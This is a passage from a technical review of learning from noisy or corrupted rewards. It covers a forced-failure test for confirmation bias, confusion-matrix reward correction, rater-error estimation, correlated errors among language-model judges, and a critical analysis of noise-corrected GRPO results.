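A user whose belief about the option is Beta(5, 1) expects it to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's belief is Beta(5, 17), and they expect a success rate of 23%, which is lower than the 33% and 38% they expect from the two alternatives in the simulation. A biased user who perceived every failure as a success has the belief Beta(21, 1) and expects a success rate of 95%.

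The guarantee requires both types of user to start the test with the same beliefs, and the observer needs to know those beliefs to calculate how long the run must be. The user must also be confident enough at the start. For an initial belief of Beta(A, B) and a permitted error δ, the condition is

C × B^p × [1/(A + B)^p + 1/(A + B + 1)^p + …] ≤ δ/6.

The left side is an upper limit on the probability that a biased user notices even one failure during the run. The proof allows for four other events that could mislead the observer, such as an unbiased user happening to draw a high value for the failing option, and limits the probability of each to δ/6 as well. For δ = 0.1, a run of 260 failures is therefore sufficient. In the simulation, 16 failures were enough to classify 95% of users correctly when the two types were equally common.

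The observer can also run the test without forcing the user's choices, by waiting for the user to pick the option and making it fail each time. An unbiased user soon stops picking it, while a biased one continues. This version takes longer but exposes unbiased users to fewer failures. Its guarantee also requires that a biased user be unlikely to switch to another option during the test.

The table shows how both versions performed at 95% accuracy as the bias weakened. The second column follows from the bias formula, with p = 2 and a starting belief of Beta(5, 1).

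| C | Failures a biased user notices at the start | Rounds, forced choices | Rounds, free choices | Failures for an unbiased user, free choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03% | 16.1 | 27.0 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 8% | 18.0 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 11% | 23.7 | Not reached in 600 | – |

The main result, in the first row, is for a user who initially notices about one failure in 3,600. The test still works far outside the range that the theorem covers, but the version with free choices stops working while the user still misses almost nine failures in ten. The bias fades once the user notices a failure. With C = 4, a single noticed failure lowers the expected success rate from 83% to 71%, which triples the chance of noticing the next one, so the user soon behaves much like an unbiased user.

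Biechy and colleagues also gave Qwen3-4B the record of choices and forced failures and asked it to classify the users. Its yes-or-no answers were right 68% of the time with forced choices and 55% with free ones. Its confidence scores were much more informative, ranking a biased user above an unbiased one in up to 92% of pairs with forced choices. The model therefore detected the difference between the two types but set the threshold for its yes-or-no answers in the wrong place.

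### Why the test can miss a fixed filter

Suppose a user overlooks a quarter of successes but perceives every failure correctly, so u is 0.75 and v is 0. This user and the matching unbiased user both see a forced failure as a failure. All other rounds are unchanged for both users, so no number of forced failures can distinguish them.

If v is above zero, the biased user perceives some of the forced failures as successes, and the equivalence no longer holds. How well an observer could exploit this is unknown. With u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, an option that always fails appears to the biased user to succeed 30% of the time, but no option can look worse to that user. Both users would eventually prefer an alternative that sometimes succeeds, so the observer would have to tell them apart by how long they take to switch.

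### Does the model describe people?

The test relies on a confident user barely noticing failures. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) provide some support for this in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*. They recorded people's brain activity after a decision and found that high confidence amplified the processing of confirming evidence and eliminated the processing of disconfirming evidence.

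Experiments on repeated choice suggest something weaker. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, had two groups of 20 people choose repeatedly between two options. One group saw only the outcome of the option they chose, while the other also saw what the rejected option would have paid. People in the second group learned more from wins on the chosen option and losses on the rejected one than from the opposite outcomes. The best-fitting model uses a fixed, lower learning rate for outcomes that contradict the choice, so those outcomes count for less but are never ignored. If each failure moved the user's estimate only a tenth of the way towards zero, 16 failures would reduce it from 83% to 15%, and the user would probably leave.

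The forced version may also switch off the bias that the observer wants to detect. *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a research summary from the École normale supérieure in Paris, describes four experiments by Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues with about a hundred participants. People gave good news extra weight only after choices they had made freely, and weighed good and bad news equally when the experimenters chose for them. The version with free choices avoids this problem, but it is the first to stop working as the bias weakens.

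Habit can produce the opposite error, making an unbiased user look biased. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran simulated people who learn equally from good and bad news but tend to repeat earlier choices whatever the outcome. When the better of two options became the worse one, they were slow to switch, like people with confirmation bias. The forced-failure test would probably label some of them biased. When the researchers reanalysed ten published experiments with a method that allows for habit, only five still showed a significant difference between the two learning rates, although the pooled result remained significant.

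Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a task that separates confirmation bias from habit without faking any outcomes. People first learn about two good options and two bad ones, and see the results of both the chosen and the rejected option. Within each pair, the average payout is the same, but one option's payouts vary more. People then choose between the two good options and between the two bad ones, without feedback. Someone with confirmation bias should prefer the more variable good option and the steadier bad one. Someone acting from habit should have no preference in either pair, and someone who likes risk should prefer the more variable option in both. The team has so far tested the design only in simulation.

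Biechy and colleagues tested the language model Qwen3-4B for confirmation bias by giving it a history that made it more or less confident in an option, followed by a clear failure. It reported some failures as successes, and did so more often as its confidence rose, with a peak of 35% at a confidence of 0.83. They consider this close to their definition, but the part of the definition that creates the trap requires the share of misreported failures to approach 100%, which did not happen in tests up to a confidence of 0.95. With the fitted values C = 36 and p = 1.17, a user whose belief included one failure would need roughly 10^24 remembered successes to meet the test's confidence condition at δ = 0.1.

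### The cost to the user

To run this test, a recipe app would have to make some of a user's dinners fail. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, and think fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They recommend low-stakes settings where people have consented and the counter-evidence is real. Letting people choose freely reduces the failures for an unbiased user from about 16 to 10, but a biased user who keeps returning experiences a failure in nearly every round.

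The test may also label a reasonable user as biased. Someone who has had good results with a recipe for years may sensibly blame a sudden run of bad dinners on a faulty oven, and the test would count this as bias. Even a correct classification doesn't tell the observer which option is best for the user, since a trapped user's choices mostly reflect which option they happened to trust first. To work that out, the observer would need a model of how the bias operates, as in the simulations by Chan and colleagues.

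### Whether watching could be enough

Nobody has settled whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from choices alone. The proof for the fixed filter doesn't apply to confirmation bias in general, because an option's apparent success rate rises with the user's confidence, and no fixed rate reproduces that exactly. The proof does cover the extreme case of a user who perceives every outcome as a success. This user fits both definitions of bias and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options never fail. The choices of less extreme users may contain usable evidence, but a user who has been trapped for a long time will look much like someone who has found an excellent option.

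If many users face the same options, their combined choices might reveal the options' true success rates. The observer could then identify most biased users without intervening and test only the doubtful ones. This wouldn't work if the success rates could vary arbitrarily from user to user, because a population of biased users could then behave exactly like an unbiased population whose options had different success rates.

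## Estimating a reward confusion matrix from repeated feedback

An observer who sees only a user's choices can't detect a fixed filter on the user's experience. A learner that sees the filtered rewards has more information, because it can take the same action in the same situation many times and compare the scores. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2020) used such repeated scores to estimate the confusion matrix without any true labels, then inverted the matrix to correct the rewards.

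These methods assume that errors are random and occur at the same rates in every state. This excludes most of the worlds that the No Free Lunch theorem for corrupt rewards depends on, including the one where the shower's sensor always shows 1 while the other sensors work.

### The corrected reward

Suppose first that the learner knows the error rates and that the true reward is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. The aim is to replace each observed reward with a number that makes the averages come out right. Let a be the replacement for an observed 1, and b the replacement for an observed 0. A good outcome shows a 1 with probability 1 − FNR, and a bad one does so with probability FPR, so a and b must satisfy

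(1 − FNR) × a + FNR × b = 1

FPR × a + (1 − FPR) × b = 0.

The solution is a = (1 − FPR)/J and b = −FPR/J. With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, J is 0.7, so an observed 1 counts as 1.286 and an observed 0 as −0.143. Good outcomes then average 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1, and bad ones average 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.

With two reward levels, the correction subtracts FPR from the observed reward and divides by J. If J is positive and every episode has the same length, this doesn't change which policy scores best, so a learner could skip it. The correction matters when J is negative, or when a policy can change the length of episodes and therefore the total FPR subtracted.

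With more than two reward levels, random errors can change the ranking of outcomes. Suppose outcomes are worth 0, 2 or 3, and the sensor shows 0 for 40% of the 3s but makes no other mistakes. The best outcome then has an average observed reward of 1.8, so the learner ranks it below the outcome worth 2. Counting each observed 3 as 5 brings the average back to 3.

For the general form, write the confusion matrix C with one row for each true level and one column for each observed level, and put the values of the levels in a column R. The corrected rewards R̂ must satisfy C R̂ = R, which gives

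R̂ = C⁻¹ R

whenever the determinant of C is not zero. If rewards are continuous, Wang and colleagues divide their range into intervals and treat each interval as a level. Narrower intervals reduce the rounding error but leave a larger matrix to estimate.

### What the correction costs

Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with the corrected rewards still converges to the best policy. But the corrected rewards vary more than the true ones, so learning takes more data. The upper bound on the number of samples grows with 1/det(C)². With two reward levels, det(C) equals J, so this factor is about 2 at J = 0.7 and 100 at J = 0.1.

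The bound on the variance of the corrected reward grows in the same way. For M levels and a maximum reward of R_max, it is

M² × R_max² / det(C)².

The actual variance can be far below this limit. In the example with J = 0.7, the variance for a good outcome is 0.33, while the bound is 8.2. But the variance does grow as J shrinks. If FPR and FNR are both 0.45, an observed 1 counts as 5.5 and an observed 0 as −4.5, so the learner must detect a true difference of 1 using scores that vary between two values 10 apart.

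One way to reduce the variance is to mix the corrected reward with the observed one, though this brings back some of the bias. Another is to average rewards over many steps. When Wang and colleagues combined averaging with the correction on a pole-balancing task, it helped in several cases. Averaging alone generally failed to produce the best policy, because it reduces variance but not bias.

### Taking the majority as the truth

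When the error rates are unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate them during training:

1. Begin with no correction, and store the observed rewards for each combination of state and action.
2. Once every combination has enough scores, take the most frequent score in each as its true reward.
3. Group the combinations by this presumed true reward. The share of each observed level within a group gives one row of the confusion matrix.
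4. Invert the matrix, train on the corrected rewards, and update the estimate as new scores arrive.

For example, suppose one action scores 1 in eight of ten trials, and another scores 1 in one of ten. Their majority scores are 1 and 0. Two of the first action's scores differ from its majority score, which gives an estimated FNR of 0.2, and one of the second's does, which gives an estimated FPR of 0.1.

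The estimates need many scores for each action, because the majority verdict is computed from those same scores, so at least half of them always agree with it. If a verifier reverses 40% of its verdicts and the learner has three scores for each action, on average only 24% of the scores will disagree with the majority. The learner will then underestimate the error rate and correct for too little of the error.

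Even with unlimited repeats, the procedure works only if the true reward for each combination is fixed. A slot machine that pays out 80% of the time produces the same scores as one that always pays out but has a sensor that misses 20% of the payouts. The majority vote treats both machines as if they always pay out. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict the estimation step to deterministic true rewards, although the correction also works for random ones.

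The correct score must also be the most frequent one. With two levels, both error rates must therefore be below one half, which is stricter than requiring J to be positive. If FPR is 0.1 and FNR is 0.6, J is 0.3, but most scores for a good outcome are 0, so the vote labels it bad. With many levels the requirement is weaker, because a correct score that appears only 30% of the time is still the most frequent if the wrong scores are spread widely enough.

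Finally, the errors must vary from one trial to the next. The verifier that accepts off-by-one answers to large keys passes the same wrong answer every time, so the majority label is "correct" and the estimated error rate is zero. Many checkers used to train language models are deterministic programs, so scoring one response repeatedly reveals none of their errors. Scoring different responses to the same question doesn't solve this, because their true rewards may differ.

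### The control and Atari experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated control tasks and several Atari games, adding the noise themselves. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the agent earns 1 for every step until the pole falls, up to 200 steps. The noise changed some of these rewards to −1. With 10% of rewards changed, Q-learning scored 170 when trained on the observed rewards and 182 when trained with the estimated correction. With 70% changed, the scores were 57 and 172. The observed reward then averages −0.4 per step, so an agent that maximizes it does best by dropping the pole early.

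The good result at 70% is puzzling. If most scores are −1, a majority vote should take −1 as the true reward, and the resulting correction should still teach the agent to drop the pole. The agent presumably had other information about which level was correct. The version with known error rates, which scored 178, doesn't have this problem.

The Atari agents used PPO, a common policy-gradient method. The table gives their average scores at a noise level of 30%.

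| Game | Observed rewards | Corrected, known error rates | Corrected, estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 538 | 1,669 | 1,543 |
| Carnival | 920 | 4,220 | 4,094 |
| Phoenix | 2,600 | 4,172 | 2,589 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,110 | 1,470 | 1,591 |
| Seaquest | 409 | 728 | 262 |

Wang and colleagues report an 81% improvement with estimated rates, which matches the increase in the five games' combined score. Carnival accounts for about 70% of that increase, while the score did not improve in Phoenix and fell in Seaquest. Estimation is harder in these games because the agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so the researchers treated neighbouring frames as one state to get repeated scores.

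The corrected rewards sometimes led to better results than the true rewards. Wang and colleagues suggest that the added variation made the agents explore more. They also changed the error rates three times during training on a small artificial problem, and the estimate adjusted to each change because it used only recent scores.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers generated the noise from a confusion matrix, so they tested the method only where its central assumption holds. But researchers have since used the formula to train language models, measuring the error rates it needs on labelled answers.

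### Estimating raters' errors from their agreement

The idea of estimating error rates without true labels is much older. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) considered patient records in which several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the right answer. They looked for the error rates that make the recorded answers most probable.

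Dawid and Skene's method usually starts from something like a majority vote, then alternates between two steps until the estimates stop changing. The first step estimates each rater's confusion matrix by comparing the rater's answers with the current estimates of the true labels. The second uses these matrices to recalculate the probability of each true label, so that reliable raters count for more. Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure way" to reach the estimates. Unlike the majority vote of Wang and colleagues, the method allows error rates to differ between raters and estimates how uncertain each label is.

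Agreement between raters can reveal their error rates only if their errors are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the true label is known, one rater's mistake doesn't help predict whether another rater also made one. Under this assumption, a yes-or-no label and k raters give 2k + 1 unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the share of items whose true label is yes. The answers provide 2^k − 1 independent frequencies. At least three raters are therefore needed, because two give only three equations for five unknowns, while three give seven equations for seven unknowns.

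Three raters are in fact enough in nearly all cases. Let π be the share of correct answers. The covariance between the verdicts of raters 1 and 2, which measures how much more often they agree than chance predicts, is

c₁₂ = π(1 − π) × J₁ × J₂.

With three raters there are three such covariances, and combining them gives

c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = π(1 − π) × J₁².

This gives the first rater's reliability, up to its sign and the factor π(1 − π). The rate at which all three raters pass an answer then determines π. The calculation fails if any rater's J is zero, because that rater's ratings carry no information, leaving only two useful raters.

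*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) uses a theorem by Kruskal to show that three conditionally independent variables identify nearly all models with more than two true levels, provided the variables take enough different values. The solution is unique only up to *label swapping*, which exchanges the names of the true levels.

The table shows what three conditionally independent verifiers would do under each of the four earlier explanations of why the original verifier passes 45% of answers. All three verifiers have the same error rates as the original.

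| Truly correct | FPR | FNR | One verifier passes | Two given verifiers both pass | All three pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 45% | 32.5% | 25.65% |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% | 27% | 20.25% |
| 45% | 0 | 0 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 75% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 45% | 27% | 20.25% |

Two verifiers are enough to separate the first three rows, but other explanations would still fit. For example, if 40% of the answers were correct, an FPR of 0.164 and an FNR of 0.121 would also lead each verifier to pass 45% of answers and both to pass 32.5%. The third verifier distinguishes this case, because all three would pass 27.4% of answers instead of 25.65%.

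The second and fourth rows remain indistinguishable with any number of verifiers because they differ only by label swapping, so choosing between them still requires assuming that J is positive. In practice, starting from the majority vote has a similar effect to making that assumption, as did the near-optimal starting point that Shah and colleagues used to learn a demonstrator's bias.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

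Now suppose the three verifiers are copies of one program. They always agree, so any two of them pass the same 45% of answers, and so do all three. This matches the third row of the table, in which the verifiers never make a mistake, but the real error rates could be those of any row. A method that relies on agreement therefore can't distinguish shared errors from accuracy.

Different language models share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers. In the main task, each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people.

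The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Majority voting was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

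Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on this task, slightly worse than majority voting. Its best result came on a task with two possible answers, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about a tenth of the gap to independent voting. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy, which requires true labels, also barely helped.

Choosing models from different developers did not make their errors independent. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two models came from different developers, and asking the judges to reason in writing raised the average correlation to 0.456. Some of the apparent errors may reflect ambiguous items on which people also disagreed. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models might share more or fewer errors.

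Shared errors also affect verifiers that score several responses to one question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures within groups of eight responses, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it. By the same formula, eight such verdicts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The survey also describes an aggregation method that models the shared causes of judges' errors and beats majority voting on most benchmarks, though nobody had tested it in reinforcement learning.

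### Predicting the most frequent reward

If the most frequent score is the true one, a learner can use that score without estimating a confusion matrix. *The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024) trains a neural network to predict how often each reward level appears for a given state and action. The agent then learns from the level with the highest predicted frequency. Because the network can generalise between similar states, the agent doesn't need to visit the same state many times. The method also avoids the variance added by dividing by a small determinant.

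Chen and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true reward exactly if there is unlimited data for every state and action, the network is flexible enough, the reward levels are known, and the true level is observed more often than any other. They point out that Wang and colleagues' estimation method also needs this last condition. A second version of the network estimates the number of levels and the range of rewards from the data.

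In simulated control tasks with the assumed kind of noise, the new method came within 5% of the best result in 40 of 57 settings. The best competing method did so in 16. The matrix correction did worse than uncorrected training on two of the four simulated robots, even though it had the true confusion matrix. Chen and colleagues suspect it did worse because it uses only the observed reward, not the state or action. They also left its scaling factor at a default value, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

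### Judging feedback by its effect on the learner

*Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tracks how much the learner changes its policy between updates, how consistently it prefers the same action and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. An algorithm sorts recent experiences into a stable and an unstable group, and the learner gives less weight to those that are probably in the unstable group. The method estimates neither the true reward nor the error rates. It assumes that unreliable feedback affects learning in a recognisable way.

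On a simulated running robot with 30% of rewards replaced by random values, the method raised the average return from 805 to 854. This gain is small compared with the standard deviations across the five training runs, which were 137 and 103. The worst run improved more, from 383 to 634. When the random replacements occurred only in certain states, the average rose from 1,054 to 1,914.

Both tests used random replacements, which pull the policy in inconsistent directions, but consistently wrong feedback may not. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a ten-label classifier and changed every label 3 to 8 and every label 5 to 6 for the first 30% of training. The network's uncertainty fell quickly as it learned the wrong labels. A learner can become confident and stable on false feedback, and this method would treat that stability as a sign of reliability.

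In a contrasting result, the researchers reversed the sign of every reward for the first 30% of training, and the estimated trust was low at first, then rose after they restored the true rewards. However, a policy also tends to change most at the start of training, so the low trust may partly reflect an untrained agent. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the method works against deliberate, adaptive deception, where the course of learning may contain no usable evidence about the feedback.

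## Calibrating a noisy reward model on labelled answers

A calibration set of labelled answers can reveal errors that judges share, which agreement between the judges can't. Engineers measure a reward model's error rates on this set and use those rates to correct the model's scores on all other answers.

### Gold Loss Correction

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, applied this idea to classifiers. They assumed that most training labels came from an unreliable source, but that a small subset was correct. Their method, Gold Loss Correction, has three steps:

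1. Train a classifier on the unreliable labels. It learns to predict the label that the unreliable source would give, mistakes included.
2. Run this classifier on the trusted examples and average its predictions for each true label. Suppose that on trusted photographs of cats, it gives "cat" an average probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3. These two numbers form the cat row of the confusion matrix.
3. Train a new classifier to predict the true labels. On trusted examples, compare its predictions with the labels directly. On all others, first pass its predictions through the confusion matrix, which turns a prediction of the true label into a prediction of the unreliable one.

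The trusted examples don't need unreliable labels of their own, because the first classifier supplies them. The method significantly outperformed earlier ones on image and text tasks at several noise levels, but its single matrix can describe only random errors.

### Training on groups of responses

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) applies calibration to the reinforcement learning of language models. *Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, is a common training method that compares several responses to the same question. In the paper's experiments, the model writes five responses to each question, and each response gets an observed reward of 1 or 0. A response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage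 less likely.

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Both methods also subtract a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, for drifting from the starting model.

### Measuring the error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with 7,473 training questions. They set aside 20% of these and changed numbers in half of the correct answers, leaving 747 correct and 747 wrong answers. For code, they put bugs into correct programs. They then ran existing reward models on these answers and counted a positive score as a pass. The last column of the table shows the factor by which the correction later multiplies the differences between rewards.

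| Reward model | Task | FPR | FNR | J | 1/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow, 8 billion parameters | Mathematics | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| AceMath, 7 billion | Mathematics | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| RM-Mistral, 7 billion | Code | 0.53 | 0.233 | 0.24 | 4.2 |

Because the correction divides by J, its accuracy depends on the relative error in J. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this error is at most δ, with probability at least 1 − η, if the calibration set contains at least

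2 × ln(4/η) / (δ² × J²)

answers of each kind. At 95% confidence, 747 answers guarantee an error of at most 23.5% for RLHFlow and 18.4% for AceMath. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 4,100 answers of each kind for RLHFlow, 2,500 for AceMath and 15,600 for RM-Mistral. The formula is cautious, though. The usual approximation for proportions gives a 95% interval of about ±10% for RLHFlow with 747 answers of each kind, and ±6% for AceMath.

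The published rates suggest that the actual sample may have been smaller than 747 answers. RLHFlow's rates are 0.2157 and 0.3235 to four decimal places, which match 22 and 33 answers out of 102 but no whole number of answers out of 747. AceMath's rates also fit a sample of 102. With 102 answers, the interval for RLHFlow would be about ±26%.

A more serious concern is that spoiled answers may not resemble the policy's mistakes. Changing a number in a correct solution usually makes one step contradict the next, but a language model that misreads a question may write a consistent solution to the wrong problem. A reward model could reject 98% of the spoiled answers, as AceMath did, and still accept many of these consistent but wrong solutions. The correct answers in the calibration set also come from the dataset, so AceMath's high false-negative rate may partly reflect an unfamiliar writing style.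 Fiedler's tests showed that a judge's error rates can depend heavily on which model wrote the answers.

### Why dividing by the standard deviation cancels the correction

El Mansouri and colleagues use the same corrected reward as Wang and colleagues, which subtracts FPR from the observed reward and divides by J. This correction alone has no effect in GRPO.

| | Reward for a pass | Reward for a fail | Group average | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
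|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 1.22 | −0.82 |
| Corrected | 1.286 | −0.143 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1.22 | −0.82 |

Subtracting the group's average removes any constant the correction added, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor it multiplied by, so the advantages stay the same.

To avoid this, El Mansouri and colleagues divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have. They start from the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that comes from the reward model's errors:

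true variance ≈ corrected variance − [s × FNR × (1 − FNR) + (1 − s) × FPR × (1 − FPR)] / J²,

where s is the group's average corrected reward, which estimates the share of correct responses. The square root of the result replaces the usual divisor.

This estimate is right on average, but five responses are too few to make it reliable. With AceMath's rates, a group with four passes and one fail has an estimated variance of −0.32, although a variance can't be negative. RLHFlow's rates also give a negative estimate. El Mansouri and colleagues replace negative estimates with a small positive number, so these groups can have very large advantages.

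The formula also assumes that the reward model errs independently on each response, but *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that verifier errors within a group are correlated. Shared errors add less variation within the group than independent errors would, so the formula subtracts too much.

### Results

The first six rows of the table give accuracy on GSM8K, and the last two on APPS, a collection of programming problems. When applied to Dr. GRPO, the method only corrects the reward, because Dr. GRPO has no divisor to replace.

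| Model trained | Reward model | Method | No correction | Reward corrected | Reward and divisor corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath | Dr. GRPO | 52.52% | 59.21% | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RLHFlow | Dr. GRPO | 63.98% | 68.50% | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath | Dr. GRPO | 70.90% | 73.20% | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RLHFlow | Dr. GRPO | 72.61% | 74.88% | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath | GRPO | 72.37% | 73.13% | 75.18% |
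| Qwen3-0.6B | RLHFlow | GRPO | 76.47% | 72.82% | 79.12% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral | Dr. GRPO | 9.01% | 10.50% | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral | Dr. GRPO | 8.55% | 8.68% | – |

In El Mansouri and colleagues' algebra, correcting only the reward leaves every advantage unchanged, so it should not affect the result. They take the fall from 76.47% to 72.82% with this correction as confirmation that GRPO needs both corrections, but it is probably a difference between training runs, each of which used a single random seed. If so, the gain from 76.47% to 79.12% could also be chance.

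The evidence for Dr. GRPO is stronger. Besides the tests with real reward models, El Mansouri and colleagues ran 16 comparisons in which they randomly reversed true rewards at known rates. Across both sets of tests, the correction improved accuracy in all 22 comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck, although the size of each gain is uncertain.

The correction usually recovered only part of the accuracy lost to noise. With an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.4, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.33% to 62.21%, and the correction raised it to 68.31%. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the same rates reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 52.24% to 24.87%, and the correction raised it to 31.58%. Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points on MATH at these rates, so J alone doesn't determine how much accuracy a model loses.

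At a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.04% with the correction, compared with 65.69% when it trained on the true rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may act as regularisation, which helps a model generalise. On average, though, the corrected update matches the update from true rewards, so the extra five points must come from something else, such as the added randomness or variation between runs.

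### What the correction can change

For Dr. GRPO, a short calculation shows what the correction does. Write r for a response's observed reward and m for the group's average. The corrected advantage is

(r − FPR)/J − (m − FPR)/J = (r − m)/J.

FPR cancels out, and if the same pair of rates applies to every question, as it did in these experiments, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. As long as the estimated J is positive, this doesn't change which response has the higher advantage. If AceMath accepts a wrong answer and rejects a correct one in the same group, the wrong answer still has the higher advantage after the correction, and the gap is 1.7 times as large.

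What does change is the size of each update and the balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting. Training with the correction maximises

average advantage / J − β × drift.

Multiplying this expression by J doesn't change which policy maximises it, and gives

average advantage − βJ × drift.

The correction is therefore equivalent to weakening the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues set β to 0.01, and the correction weakens the penalty relative to the reward as much as reducing β to about 0.006 for AceMath, 0.005 for RLHFlow and 0.002 for RM-Mistral. The correction also changes the update size, but this matters less because their optimiser, AdamW, scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients. An uncorrected run with a lower β should give nearly the same result without a calibration set. They don't report such a run, so nobody knows how much of the gain developers could get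 by tuning β alone.

El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that with β fixed, noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles. The size of this effect depends on β. In an idealised version of Dr. GRPO, where the policy can freely adjust its responses to each question, training eventually multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(J/β). With β at 0.01 and J at 0.46, this factor is about 10^20, so the policy would almost always be right despite the noise. The losses in the experiments must therefore have other causes, such as the limited length of training or a small model's limited ability to learn from noisy updates.

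The training set-up also contributed to the losses. GRPO normally uses *clipping*, which limits how much one update can change a response's probability, but El Mansouri and colleagues turned it off in their main experiments. They restored it in a short test on Llama-3.2-1B with an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3. Accuracy was 47.04% with neither clipping nor the correction, 52.78% with the correction alone, 53.79% with clipping alone and 58.81% with both. Clipping helped about as much as the correction, and each raised accuracy further when added to the other.

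For a given J, multiplying by 1/J also applies the same correction whether most errors are false positives or false negatives. Rad and colleagues found that a high false-positive rate often does more damage than a high false-negative rate at the same J. Gupta and Joshi report a test on code in which the model scored 20.8 without noise. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

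*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added errors to the rewards for two small Qwen models on GSM8K and varied the number of responses sampled per question. The accuracy gap between training with noisy and clean rewards persisted even with much more computation. This suggests that noise does more than slow learning, so developers may not be able to make up for it by training longer or sampling more responses.

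The calculation also shows why a poor calibration set may do little harm. If the estimated J is 20% too low, the effective penalty is 20% weaker than intended. Calibration is dangerous when the reward model has a positive J on spoiled answers but a negative one on the policy's own. The model then tends to score the policy's wrong answers above its correct ones, and the correction makes training favour the wrong answers more strongly.

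Measuring the error rates separately for each question would change how much each question counts, but it would not reorder the responses within a group. Reordering them requires error rates that differ between responses to the same question, for example between long and short ones. Changing the passing score can also help. AceMath rejected 39% of correct answers and accepted only 2% of wrong ones, so a lower passing score might let more correct answers through.

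### Correcting with only the false-negative rate

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive two corrections for the same kind of training. The *backward correction* turns the observed reward into an unbiased estimate of the true reward, which requires both the false-positive and false-negative rates. The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate. It reweights the terms of the policy update so that, on average, the update points in the same direction as it would with true rewards.

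The update can work when only FNR is known. Suppose a response gets a weight of FNR if it passes and FNR − 1 if it fails. If FNR is 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct response passes 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If FPR is 0.1, a wrong response has an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. In general, the average weight is zero for a correct response and −J for a wrong one, where J = 1 − FNR − FPR. As long as J is positive, the update makes wrong responses less likely, whatever the value of FPR.

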